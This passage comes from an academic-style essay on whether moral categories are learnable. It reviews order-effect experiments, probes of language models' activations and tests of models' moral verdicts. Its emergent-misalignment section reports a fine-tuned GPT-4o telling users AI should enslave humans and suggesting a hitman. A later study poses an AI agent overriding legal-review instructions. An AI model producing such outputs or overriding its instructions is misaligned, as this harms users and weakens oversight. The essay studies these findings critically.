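| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |
| All six | 44–46% | 57–63% |

COMETH greatly improved the predictions for three actions and made them worse for the other three. For lies, it did about as well as picking one of the three answers at random. The successes may also be somewhat inflated, because the language model seems to have been given all the scenarios for an action, including the held-out ones, already sorted into groups, before it proposed the descriptions.

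COMETH learns different features and weights for each action, but within an action it adds up the features' separate contributions. This allows a limited kind of interaction, in which a circumstance such as consent can matter for euthanasia but not for a protest. The results therefore favour a few interactions for killing and stealing, but none of the five possibilities for lying. Poor descriptions may explain some of the failures, because features the researchers chose by hand worked well for euthanasia and illegal protest.

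The method also resembles McDowell's account of moral categories, in that scenarios in the same group need have nothing in common except how people react to them. The last two steps test whether someone could pick out the group using non-evaluative descriptions. This mostly worked for killing and stealing, which is some evidence against shapelessness for those verdicts. However, the imaginary armed attacker shows how evaluation can get back into the descriptions.

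### From one dilemma to another

If people compare new cases with remembered ones, a verdict on one case should influence their verdict on a similar case. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) tested this in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* with trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway train is about to kill three people. In Switch, a bystander can send the train down another track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the train is to throw a heavy person off a bridge in front of it. In PosPush, the bystander can push the three people off the track, but the train will then kill someone further down the line.

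Participants read two of the dilemmas and rated whether the bystander should act, from 1 (certainly no) to 6 (certainly yes). Each of these experiments had between 135 and 172 participants after the researchers removed careless ones.

| Pair | Dilemma | Rating when read first | Rating when read second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| | Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| PosPush and Switch | Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 |
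| | PosPush | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push and PosPush | PosPush | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| | Push | 2.08 | 2.20 |

Reading Push first made people much less willing to approve of Switch, but reading Switch first had no effect on approval of Push. Approval of Switch rose after PosPush, but the rise was small and might be due to chance. Push and PosPush did not affect each other, although both involve pushing people and look very similar in the drawings participants saw.

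Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the pattern by the causal structure of the two cases. In Switch, redirecting the train separately saves three people and kills one, so a reader can focus on either effect. Push draws attention to the killing, and readers who then turn to Switch focus on the killing there too. In Push, the three survive only because the heavy person's body stops the train. Following how they are saved means considering the death, so even a reader who has been thinking about rescue cannot see Push as simply a rescue.

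The same pattern appeared with other stories. In one pair, a bystander saves three people from a fire either by using an injured man as a battering ram or by pressing a button that puts out the fire but suffocates him. In others, the threat is a shark or poisonous gas. Among 532 participants, approval of acts like pressing the button fell from 3.87 to 3.33 after a story like the battering ram one, while approval of using the victim as a means to the rescue stayed at about 2.6 or 2.7. The results were similar when the two stories had different settings.

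A simpler explanation would be that people are less sure about Switch than about Push, so their judgments of Switch are easier to influence. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this by raising the number of people the bystander could save to 1,000. Ratings of Push rose to near the middle of the scale and ratings of Switch moved towards the top, but Push still influenced Switch and not the other way round.

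These results favour the view that people compare new cases with remembered ones, but not by simple distance alone. The distance between Push and Switch is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why Push influences judgments of Switch but not the reverse. The earlier case seems to change which features of the later one people attend to. In a conceptual space, this would mean that reading Push changes the weights of the dimensions before the reader reaches Switch.

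The causal explanation may still be incomplete. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) describes order effects that occur in dilemmas with little emotional force, and even when participants judge only whether an act breaks a rule. These findings mostly support Wiegmann and Waldmann. But when the bystander sacrifices an object instead of a person, the effect either disappears or runs in both directions, and the causal account does not explain why.

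### One case against a principle

Cases can also change people's minds about principles. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people how far they agreed that one should always use "whatever means necessary" to save as many lives as possible. Most people agree strongly with this. Before answering, some participants considered whether to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

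People who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than a control group did. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 about six hours later. Only 67 of the 195 participants came back for the second session, but their first answers were similar to those of the people who dropped out.

A second experiment tested whether the change depended on asking people about the principle straight away. Some participants read the dilemma in the morning and rated the principle in the evening. They still agreed with it less than the control group did. A random member of the control group would rate the principle higher than a random reader of the transplant case 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

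Horne and colleagues interpret this as people revising a belief to make it consistent with their verdict. They acknowledge that some participants may at first have understood "whatever means necessary" to exclude killing an innocent person. For those people, the case may have changed their reading of the sentence rather than their belief.

On either interpretation, participants used a verdict about a case to correct a general principle, as particularists recommend. But generalists also use counterexamples to improve principles. The experiment fits rules with exceptions best, because people could keep the aim of saving the most lives and exclude cases like the transplant. It does not show that they did this, since Horne and colleagues did not report verdicts on further dilemmas that would show where the new exception ends.

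### Is there a single category to learn?

If people's verdicts on Switch depend on what they have just read (an order effect), and different people give different verdicts anyway, perhaps there is no moral category to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) cites evidence that professional philosophers are also prone to order effects, so this objection applies to experts too.

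The order effects are too systematic to support the view that verdicts follow no stable pattern. Wiegmann and Waldmann predicted which dilemmas' verdicts would shift and in which direction, and verdicts on Push hardly changed in any of the experiments. A learner could allow for the effect by recording what each person had read beforehand, or reduce it by collecting verdicts in different orders. Collecting more verdicts would not help if everyone had read Push first, because all the errors would be in the same direction.

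Disagreement between people is a more serious problem. When Kwon and colleagues analysed participants separately, the simulation of everyone leaving the queue helped to predict verdicts for 64% of them, the change in total time for 51%, and the change in inequality for 26%. The formula that fits the average well may therefore describe few individuals accurately, as with Verheyen and Peterson's map of moral principles. There may be many overlapping categories, one for each way of weighing the same considerations.

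The experiments also exaggerate how much people disagree. Morlat and colleagues deliberately started from ambiguous dilemmas and passed over those where most people's verdicts are clear. Small samples also make the verdicts look less orderly than they are. If 60% of people would support an act and 40% would blame the agent, a sample of 17 produces the wrong majority about one time in five. No method could reliably predict such majorities, even with exact information about the whole population's views.

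A category can be learnable away from its boundary even if people disagree about where the boundary lies. Almost everyone condemns the transplant, and nobody in the queue experiment thought that leaving the line was always wrong. A learner who reproduced these verdicts and was uncertain about Switch would have learned a lot. But someone who wants a verdict on every case must still decide whose verdicts to learn, which the data do not determine.

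People also resolve some disagreements by comparing cases. May describes how many Americans came to accept gay people in general after a child, friend or colleague they loved came out. They noticed that they respected one same-sex relationship while rejecting others like it, and many removed the inconsistency by accepting the others. They extended their verdict from a case they knew to similar ones, and learning a rule from examples of violations seems to have played little part.

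### What people judge and what is right

In all these experiments, a model succeeds if it predicts what participants say, whether or not they are right. Particularism, however, is a view about what is right and what sound judgment requires. The abstract of Wiegmann's *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas and its implication for the reliability of moral intuitions* distinguishes the principles that describe people's judgments from the principles that ought to guide them. The two sometimes coincide. People judge harm more harshly when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect, and many philosophers defend a principle that justifies this. But people also judge Switch more harshly after reading Push, and no plausible moral principle makes the rightness of redirecting a train depend on what someone has just read.

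The difference between learning a rule and learning what is wrong is especially clear in studies of rule learning. A child who concluded that the Mbuti rule against stealing did not protect villagers would have learned the rule perfectly, but stealing from villagers could still be wrong. May similarly criticizes Nichols because the learners in his account rely mainly on what parents or society call a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics.

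A particularist can therefore accept that a weighted sum predicts people's verdicts and deny that it captures the moral truth. One way to do this is to say that people go wrong in cases where a reason counts in the opposite direction from usual. This is awkward for Dancy, because his argument relies on readers' verdicts about such cases, including the stolen book and the boy who squashes worms. If ordinary verdicts about them are unreliable, his examples give his argument much less support.

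The other, more convincing response is that the experiments contain few cases where a reason that normally counts one way could count the other way. Kwon and colleagues studied one kind of act in one game and chose their measurements in advance, so a consideration that nobody expected could not have appeared. A model can predict such verdicts well even if it is never given the examples particularists rely on.

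The argument from new cases starts from people's competence at judging such cases, so evidence about their verdicts still matters to it. The queue experiment supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith to the extent that a few describable features predict people's verdicts. But it does not show that those verdicts are correct, and the argument works only if the correct verdicts follow a pattern.

Order effects are a problem for both particularists and generalists, since both test their views against cases. Readers may be more likely to see a reversal in the next example if they have just agreed that the boy's pleasure counts against squashing worms, and more likely to see outweighing if they have just read several cases in which a consideration is merely outweighed. Philosophers usually present such examples in an order that suits their argument.

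## Do language models represent moral categories as regular regions?

A language model learns from text full of praise and blame, so researchers can look inside it for patterns in people's verdicts that training may have reproduced. The model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. The list often contains 2,000 to 4,000 numbers. To represent a whole case, researchers usually take the list at the last word of its description or average the lists for all the words. Each case is then a point in a feature space.

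### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is a flat boundary fitted to such points. Fitting the training cases proves little because, by Cover's counting theorem, a flat boundary in 2,000 dimensions can produce any labelling of 64 cases. One check is whether the probe fits random labels just as well. A stricter check is to test the probe on new cases, preferably about other topics or from another source, since cases from one source often share words that give away the label.

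*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows why the source of the questions matters. Shi asked three models whether acts were acceptable, either under a stated social rule or given their outcomes. One probe was trained to distinguish these two kinds of question, and another to distinguish permissible acts from prohibited ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, both probes correctly classified all 240 test questions drawn from the same sources as the training questions. On 32 newly worded questions, the first probe got only 19 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A simple keyword search got 24 right.

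The second probe's perfect score is also suspicious, because the model itself answered only 61% of the same 240 questions correctly. Either the model contains information about the verdict that it does not use when it answers, or the probe can detect the label from the wording of the questions.

Steering tests whether a model uses what a probe finds. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations and check whether its answers change. A change shows that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't establish where the category's boundary is.

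### Convexity in trained networks

A linear probe tests only for half-spaces. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) develops two measures that test for convexity more generally.

The straight-line measure uses ten evenly spaced points on the line between the activations of two cases that the network puts in the same class. The remaining layers process each point, and the score is the share of points that the network also puts in that class.

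The other measure links each case to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route along these links between two cases of the same class. The score is the share of cases along the route that belong to the class. A curved region can score well even if straight lines between its cases leave it. This measure is a stricter test than connectedness, because the shortest route has to stay inside the region.

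Tětková and colleagues applied both measures to photographs, spoken digits, wrist movements, blood cells and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. Random labels would give a path score of about one divided by the number of classes, or 5% for the newsgroup topics. All the real scores were significantly higher than this baseline and generally rose after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

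Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be easier for the network to recognize afterwards. Jensen (2025) writes in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an account for the Technical University of Denmark, that "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn" a specialist task. But the correlations were only 0.24 when convexity was measured along straight lines and 0.22 along paths, so convexity accounts for about 5% of the differences in how easily classes were recognized. This modestly supports Gärdenfors's claim that convex concepts are easier to learn. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) also found that convexity in image models correlated with agreement with human behaviour.

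Each region in the 2023 study contains everything the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes. In the last layer, the regions are always convex along straight lines, because the network computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the largest. A network that had learned to reproduce random moral verdicts would still have a convex region for "wrong" in that layer, much as a flat boundary had to separate the verdicts in Guarini's small network. The scores from earlier layers are more informative. None of the five kinds of data involved morality, and newsgroup topics are more like broad moral concerns than like verdicts.

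### Directions for moral concerns

Two studies from 2026 looked for moral concerns inside language models. Both used moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into a few "foundations" such as care, fairness and loyalty.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and about 200 more about social conventions. To get a direction for care, for example, they subtracted the average activations for the comparison scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, none of which they had used to build the directions.

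In the seven base models, which had no training as assistants, posts about a foundation scored higher along its direction than comparison posts. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where it was widest. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random post about the foundation would outscore a random comparison post between 55% and 69% of the time. The directions therefore carry over to ordinary writing, but the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

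The gaps existed before the models were trained as assistants. That training widened the gap for care in Llama-3.1-8B and narrowed all five gaps in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering had clearer results, with answers to a moral questionnaire shifting roughly in proportion to how much of the direction Yu and colleagues added in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

Researchers conclude that the models do not reduce morality to a single dimension of harm. Separate directions are weak evidence for this, because a model has to distinguish loyalty from fairness as topics regardless of what makes acts wrong.

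In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the angles between such directions in three OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six foundations. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Each foundation had its own probe, with 2,049 parameters trained on 64 sentences.

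Every probe classified all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. Each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the directions for two moral foundations was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, including tense and grammaticality, the average was 0.013. The foundations are therefore distinct but have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson grants that this could be emotional charge, which moral sentences usually have and neutral ones lack.

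The study also included dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, care conflicts with authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. If a model represented this conflict as care plus authority, the direction for such dilemmas would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions. On average, only 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict itself.

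A particularist might welcome the remaining 88% as a sign that moral considerations interact, as Kagan suggested, but it is a mixture of real interaction and error in unknown proportions. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 32 sentences, so its direction is a noisy estimate, and in a space of 2,048 dimensions nearly all of that noise falls outside any given plane.

Reblitz-Richardson tested how much random noise the probes could withstand but did not steer the models, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model uses the directions when it answers.

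These foundation directions separate moral text from neutral text, or one moral concern from another. A direction that identifies text about fairness therefore does not separate unfair acts from fair ones.

### One direction for good and bad

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) come closer to studying verdicts in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases in which a small edit changes better to worse, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child. Of the 227 pairs they kept, 80 were moral and 107 involved prudence, manners, taste or the use of evidence. The other 40, such as a pair about a harvest, involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. The researchers then had 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters complete each phrase, and compared the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and "wrong".

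They computed the average difference in activations between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the 107 non-moral pairs about conduct, using half of the pairs at a time. Adding this difference to a model's activations made its evaluations of both moral phrases and the harvests more favourable, and the result held in all 14 models. A direction computed from the moral pairs alone was similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94.

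Attention heads are model components that bring in information from earlier words. In each model, Liga and colleagues had picked out ten heads for their effect on moral answers, and these heads also contributed just as much to answers about manners or prudence. The researchers then removed the heads' output while the models read 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral cases. This reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with at most 3% for ten random heads.

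The models can still distinguish morality from manners. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, they agreed with the annotators between 81% and 92% of the time. A model could therefore identify wrong acts as those that are both bad and a moral matter. If bad acts and moral matters each occupied a half-space, their overlap would be convex. This is an attractive account of how a moral verdict could have a regular region, but Liga and colleagues did not measure the region. Its boundary could be curved even if a single direction shifts every evaluation.

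Their study also casts doubt on some earlier methods of finding moral features, which selected features that responded more to moral prompts than to neutral ones. Most of these features turned out to respond to the word "morally". When the prompt ended in "is morally", phrases about topics such as harvests activated them at least 70% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without that word, even moral phrases barely activated them.

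*Value Entanglement* (2026) examines how some models conflate different kinds of good. It uses sentences that vary independently in morality and grammar. People easily told the two apart, rating a garbled sentence about sheltering refugees 5.83 for morality and −4.66 for grammar. Varying features separately is a good precaution for any probe, because a boundary that seems to mark wrong acts may instead mark anything bad in some way, such as bad grammar.

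### When narrow training spreads

If a model represents bad conduct in general, training it in one kind of bad conduct might also make it behave worse in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report this effect, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model sometimes told users that AI should enslave humans, or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory husband. It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

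When the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, the misconduct did not spread. The request works like what particularists call a disabler, since it stops the flaw from counting against supplying the code. Whether the misconduct spread therefore depended on a circumstance as well as on the type of act. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters.

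Several researchers have proposed that misconduct spreads from narrow training to other domains along a shared direction. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that good behaviour in many domains depends on the same few directions, so narrow training that weakens or reverses them worsens behaviour in all those domains. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo and colleagues had earlier found similar directions in models with separate narrow training, and used a direction from one model to reduce misconduct in another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that narrow training changed activations in fairly similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts, although the misconduct spread unevenly.

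Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the shared direction on more varied training sets. They rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content, and added a set in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They then compared the directions from models with different training.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
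|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

A single direction for wrongdoing should not depend on whether the wrongdoing takes the form of advice or code. But removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more often. The high cosine for unpopular tastes is just as hard to reconcile with a single direction for wrongdoing, because liking bad recorder music is not immoral. That similarity fits the finding by Liga and colleagues that models represent evaluations of conduct, taste and harvests along much the same direction.

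Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model showed less misconduct on test prompts that were further from the average training prompt, with an average correlation of −0.73. They measured this distance in the activations of the original model. The result is roughly what Gärdenfors would expect if the training examples acted as a prototype. It supports compact regions around particular kinds of example, but it is evidence against a single compact category that covers all wrongdoing.

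### Cases that would test the shape

Most of these studies used cases that were unlikely to reveal an irregular boundary. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators agreed on which version was better, and dropped pairs in which a second standard seemed equally relevant. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single, high-confidence label. These filters are a sensible way to get clean data, but they remove borderline cases and conflicts. Under the earlier rule about consent and fraud, for example, a flat boundary could separate the obvious cases even though the region of wrong acts is not convex.

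Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed one circumstance of a dilemma at a time, such as by turning anonymous hostages into the agent's family. For each kind of circumstance, they averaged the resulting changes in Llama-3.1-8B's activations to get a direction. On 32 new dilemmas, subtracting the direction suppressed the circumstance's effect on the model's choice, and adding it strengthened the effect.

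A circumstance of this kind resembles an intensifier with a similar effect across many cases. However, Sauter and Schirmer could not have found a reversal, because they gave weight only to dilemmas in which the change made the model more willing to break the rule, which excluded any in which it made the model less willing. They also varied one circumstance at a time, and acknowledge that this rules out studying interactions.

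The stolen book example allows a better test. Let a and b be the activations for the two right cases, and c and d those for the two wrong ones. If the theft and the return each shifted the activations by a fixed amount, a + b would equal c + d, and no linear probe could separate the right cases from the wrong ones. The vector a + b − c − d therefore measures how much the model combines the two facts. Each fact appears in one right case and one wrong case, so a probe could not succeed by counting words.

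A researcher could train a probe on ordinary cases and then test it on many such sets of four. If a probe trained on stolen books also classified cases with a stolen bicycle correctly, that would show that the model had learned one interaction. Correctly classifying a different kind of reversal, such as the pleasure of the boy who squashes worms, would be much better evidence for a general region of wrong acts. If the probe instead classified every theft as wrong, whatever Anna did with the book, it would have detected only what usually counts against an act.

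Testing for convexity requires cases that lie between two members of a category. A researcher could take an act that is wrong for lack of consent and another that is wrong because of fraud, then apply the straight-line measure of Tětková and colleagues to the model's activations for them. A point on that line may not correspond to any sentence, so the researcher should also write intermediate cases and ask people to judge them. The path measure avoids this problem because its paths pass only through real cases. With two verdicts, random labels would score about 50%, so a high score would be weaker evidence of convexity than it was for 20 newsgroup topics.

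None of these studies ran either test on moral verdicts. The comparison by Betley and colleagues comes closest to a reversal, since the same code had different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, but it covered only one kind of act and one kind of circumstance. Both tests also assume that the model's answers about such cases are mostly correct. If a model gets the reversals wrong, the shape of its region for "wrong" is weak evidence about the shape of wrongness.

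## Do models' moral verdicts change correctly when the circumstances change?

We can check whether a model gets reversals right by looking only at its answers, not its internal geometry. The model can err by keeping its verdict when a decisive fact has changed, or by changing it when no morally relevant fact has. A good test has to cover both errors, because a model that called every act wrong would never make the second, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would never make the first.

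### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained to predict people's judgments of everyday acts. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers. On examples from the bank that it had not seen, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a leading general language model of the time, scored 60.2%, though part of the gap may be due to its unfamiliarity with the bank's style of question.

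Chains of altered cases are more informative than average accuracy, which can be high even when a model gets rare reversals wrong. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labeled throwing a ball acceptable, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models had. These chains are illustrations, so they do not establish how often it succeeded.

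A model could also produce the verdicts in the bear chain without any interaction between features. Suppose killing a bear scores −2, saving a child adds 3, pleasing a child adds 1, and an act is acceptable if its total is positive. The totals are −2, 1 and −1, which match Delphi's three verdicts. A harder test would use a circumstance that makes one act better and another worse, as Ben's theft does for returning the book and keeping it. A model that only added up scores for phrases would fail that test, and it might rate an atrocity as acceptable if the description included enough pleasant consequences.

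After the release, the public sent Delphi more than four million queries. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi shows "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". They present it as a first step and as a descriptive model, which predicts what people judge. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea that ethical theory must sometimes yield to common moral opinion and sometimes overrule it. Delphi supplies only the common opinion. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that critics had objected that Delphi's makers were aiming at normative ethics with a method that could only teach descriptive ethics.

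A particularist would agree that opinion needs correcting but would doubt that the corrections must come from principles, since comparing cases can also correct it.

### Generating the circumstances

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, gave a model an act and asked it to supply circumstances that would make the act more or less acceptable, with an explanation for each. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. Knowing where someone lives is neutral by itself, but better if the purpose is to help them and worse if it is to spy on them.

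Rao and colleagues started with examples from GPT-3 and filtered them with a second model that imitated human ratings. They trained a smaller model on the examples that passed, had it produce more, and repeated the process. The dataset covers 115,000 acts and 578,000 circumstances, about five for each act. Annotators checked a sample of 1,000 and accepted 85.9% of the circumstances and 98.5% of the explanations. The rate was 84.2% for circumstances meant to make an act more acceptable and 87.6% for circumstances meant to make it less acceptable.

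These figures describe circumstances that had passed a strict filter. When the final model gave its single best answer for acts held out of training, human raters accepted 71% of its answers, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Raters could also say whether a circumstance changed an act's acceptability slightly or significantly, and their scores imply that about 41% of the final model's answers described circumstances that made a significant difference. Rao and colleagues report that the model also beat GPT-4, by 86% to 77%. But the automatic filter scored that comparison, and it had also selected the final model's training data, so the result probably overstates the smaller model's performance.

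The circumstances in the dataset look like the open-ended supply of enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators that particularists describe, but the explanations for them seem more orderly. Setting a fire in a field of dry grass is worse because the fire is likely to burn out of control, and the same explanation applies to fireworks and cigarettes. Väyrynen calls this the basis of a reason. If a few hundred such explanations accounted for most of the 578,000 circumstances, a generalist could write them down, but if each new kind of act needed its own, the particularist would have the better description.

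Each entry records only whether a circumstance counts for or against the act, not whether the act is right overall. Some of the circumstances are combinations, such as camping in a field of dry grass, but finding an interaction would also require separate ratings of camping and dry grass.

### Word meaning and moral meaning

Liu and colleagues doubt that models trained on such judgments learn much beyond the wording. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort 7,500 examples by moral foundation, such as fairness or authority. The examples came from two collections, SocialChem and MIC. For comparison, they also trained BERT to tell whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion.

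BERT learned to recognize opinions in new text almost as well as in its training text. On moral foundations, it did much worse on new cases than on training cases, even when the examples were explicit rules of thumb, for which its training accuracy approached 100% within a few passes through the data. Liu and colleagues then reduced the moral task to two labels and increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on new opinions rose towards 100%, but accuracy on new moral cases improved only slightly for MIC and not at all for SocialChem.

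They attribute the gap to what they call the pragmatic dilemma. Language models learn meaning from which words appear together, but two situations can raise the same moral concern without being worded alike. One of their examples pairs throwing a child out of his own birthday party with not telling one's mother about smoking weed, both of which the dataset classes as subversion of authority. One would expect pairs like this if moral categories were shapeless.

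The example also suggests that inconsistent labels may explain some of the gap, since many readers would file the birthday party under care or fairness. If annotators assign foundations inconsistently, no amount of data will bring a model close to 100% accuracy on new cases. Liu and colleagues argue from the near-perfect training accuracy that task difficulty is not the main cause of the gap, but a network can memorize inconsistent labels too. The rate at which two annotators agree on the foundation would be a better baseline than opinion mining.

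In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write moral judgments. When Mistral first had to name the moral foundation at stake, the overlap between its wording and the human judgments rose from 0.23 to 0.46 for SocialChem and from 0.07 to 0.31 for MIC, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared the models' activations for new and old cases. For more than 90% of the new cases, a model was more inclined to repeat the answer to a training case if its activations for the two were similar. They conclude that the models still generalize by resemblance, as models do in tasks about ordinary meaning.

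That is not by itself an objection to the models, since Dancy suggested that people might learn from prototypes in a similar way. The measure of resemblance also explains less than it seems to, because only about half of the ten training examples it ranked as most helpful for a new piece of opinion expressed the same opinion. With two labels, one would expect that by chance. Yet opinion mining was the task on which BERT did well with new text.

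It is unclear whether the gap persists in newer models. Liu and colleagues measured it only in BERT, and the 2026 tests below concern verdicts, a different kind of category. Yu and colleagues found foundation directions in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but these directions carried over only weakly to Reddit posts. This is slight evidence that the gap remains, though a model may distinguish foundations better than a single direction does.

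### Changes that might matter

Sauter and Schirmer, whose steering experiment appeared in the previous section, mainly studied models' answers. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, and wrote up to three altered versions of each. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one vividly described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and one replaced strangers with people close to the agent. They gave each version to 22 models 60 times.

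Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The average shift was about as large in models that usually followed the rules as in those that often broke them. A circumstance therefore added a roughly fixed amount to a model's initial likelihood of breaking the rule. A weighted sum would produce this pattern, but averages over many dilemmas can hide interactions in individual ones.

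It is less clear that the models should have shifted. Only the version with friends or family clearly changes the facts. Sauter and Schirmer meant the other two to present the same consequences more explicitly or more vividly, so someone who had already weighed them would have no new reason to change their verdict. But people shifted too. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points when the dilemma involved people close to the agent, 11 when it described suffering vividly and 8 when it made the benefits explicit. Most models reacted most strongly to the explicit benefits.

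Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without reacting to changes in them as people do, but their evidence is thin. They report 18 correlations between models' shifts and people's, three for the best-matching model from each of six providers. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be reliably distinguishable from zero, and only three of the 18 do. If the participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people judged each one. Sampling error in the human shift for a single dilemma could then be around 12 points, as large as the shifts themselves, so even a model that reacted exactly as people do might have scored poorly.

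Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less than their older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models reacted more. A smaller reaction might mean that a model stays steady under emotional pressure, or that it ignores a relevant relationship and so fails to change its verdict when it should. Sauter and Schirmer cite 2022 work by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in which models failed to apply rules flexibly in new situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, prompts that copy the structure of human reasoning about such cases reduce this failure.

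*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) presents cases in which it is clearer what should change. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a harmful spill. In one altered version, a manager permits the agent to act, which a particularist would call a disabler. In another, the agent no longer needs to act. The other two scenarios concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a bank customer's question about data policies.

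Libert and colleagues also raised the stakes in five steps. In the first scenario, these run from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They require a model's willingness to act to change in only one direction as the stakes rise. This requirement resembles the condition that kept categories in one piece in the earlier examples about harm, and particularists could reject it as a general rule by pointing to cases like blunt criticism. But it is hard to see why a model should intervene in a small spill, stand by during a larger one and intervene again in a disaster.

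None of nine leading models, each run 10,500 times, behaved coherently in all three scenarios. Success in one scenario did not predict success in another. If the models had a general ability to tell what matters in a case, it would probably carry over better between scenarios.

### Changes that should not matter

The same experiment included five paraphrases of every case, all with the same morally relevant facts and numbers. At a single level of severity, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by as much as 99 percentage points. A gap that size cannot be sampling error, because Libert and colleagues ran each wording 100 times, but it is the largest from many comparisons. The scenarios were also dilemmas in which both choices were defensible, and wording can most easily change the choice in such cases. Libert and colleagues infer that AI agents are not yet something one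 can meaningfully align, but three scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

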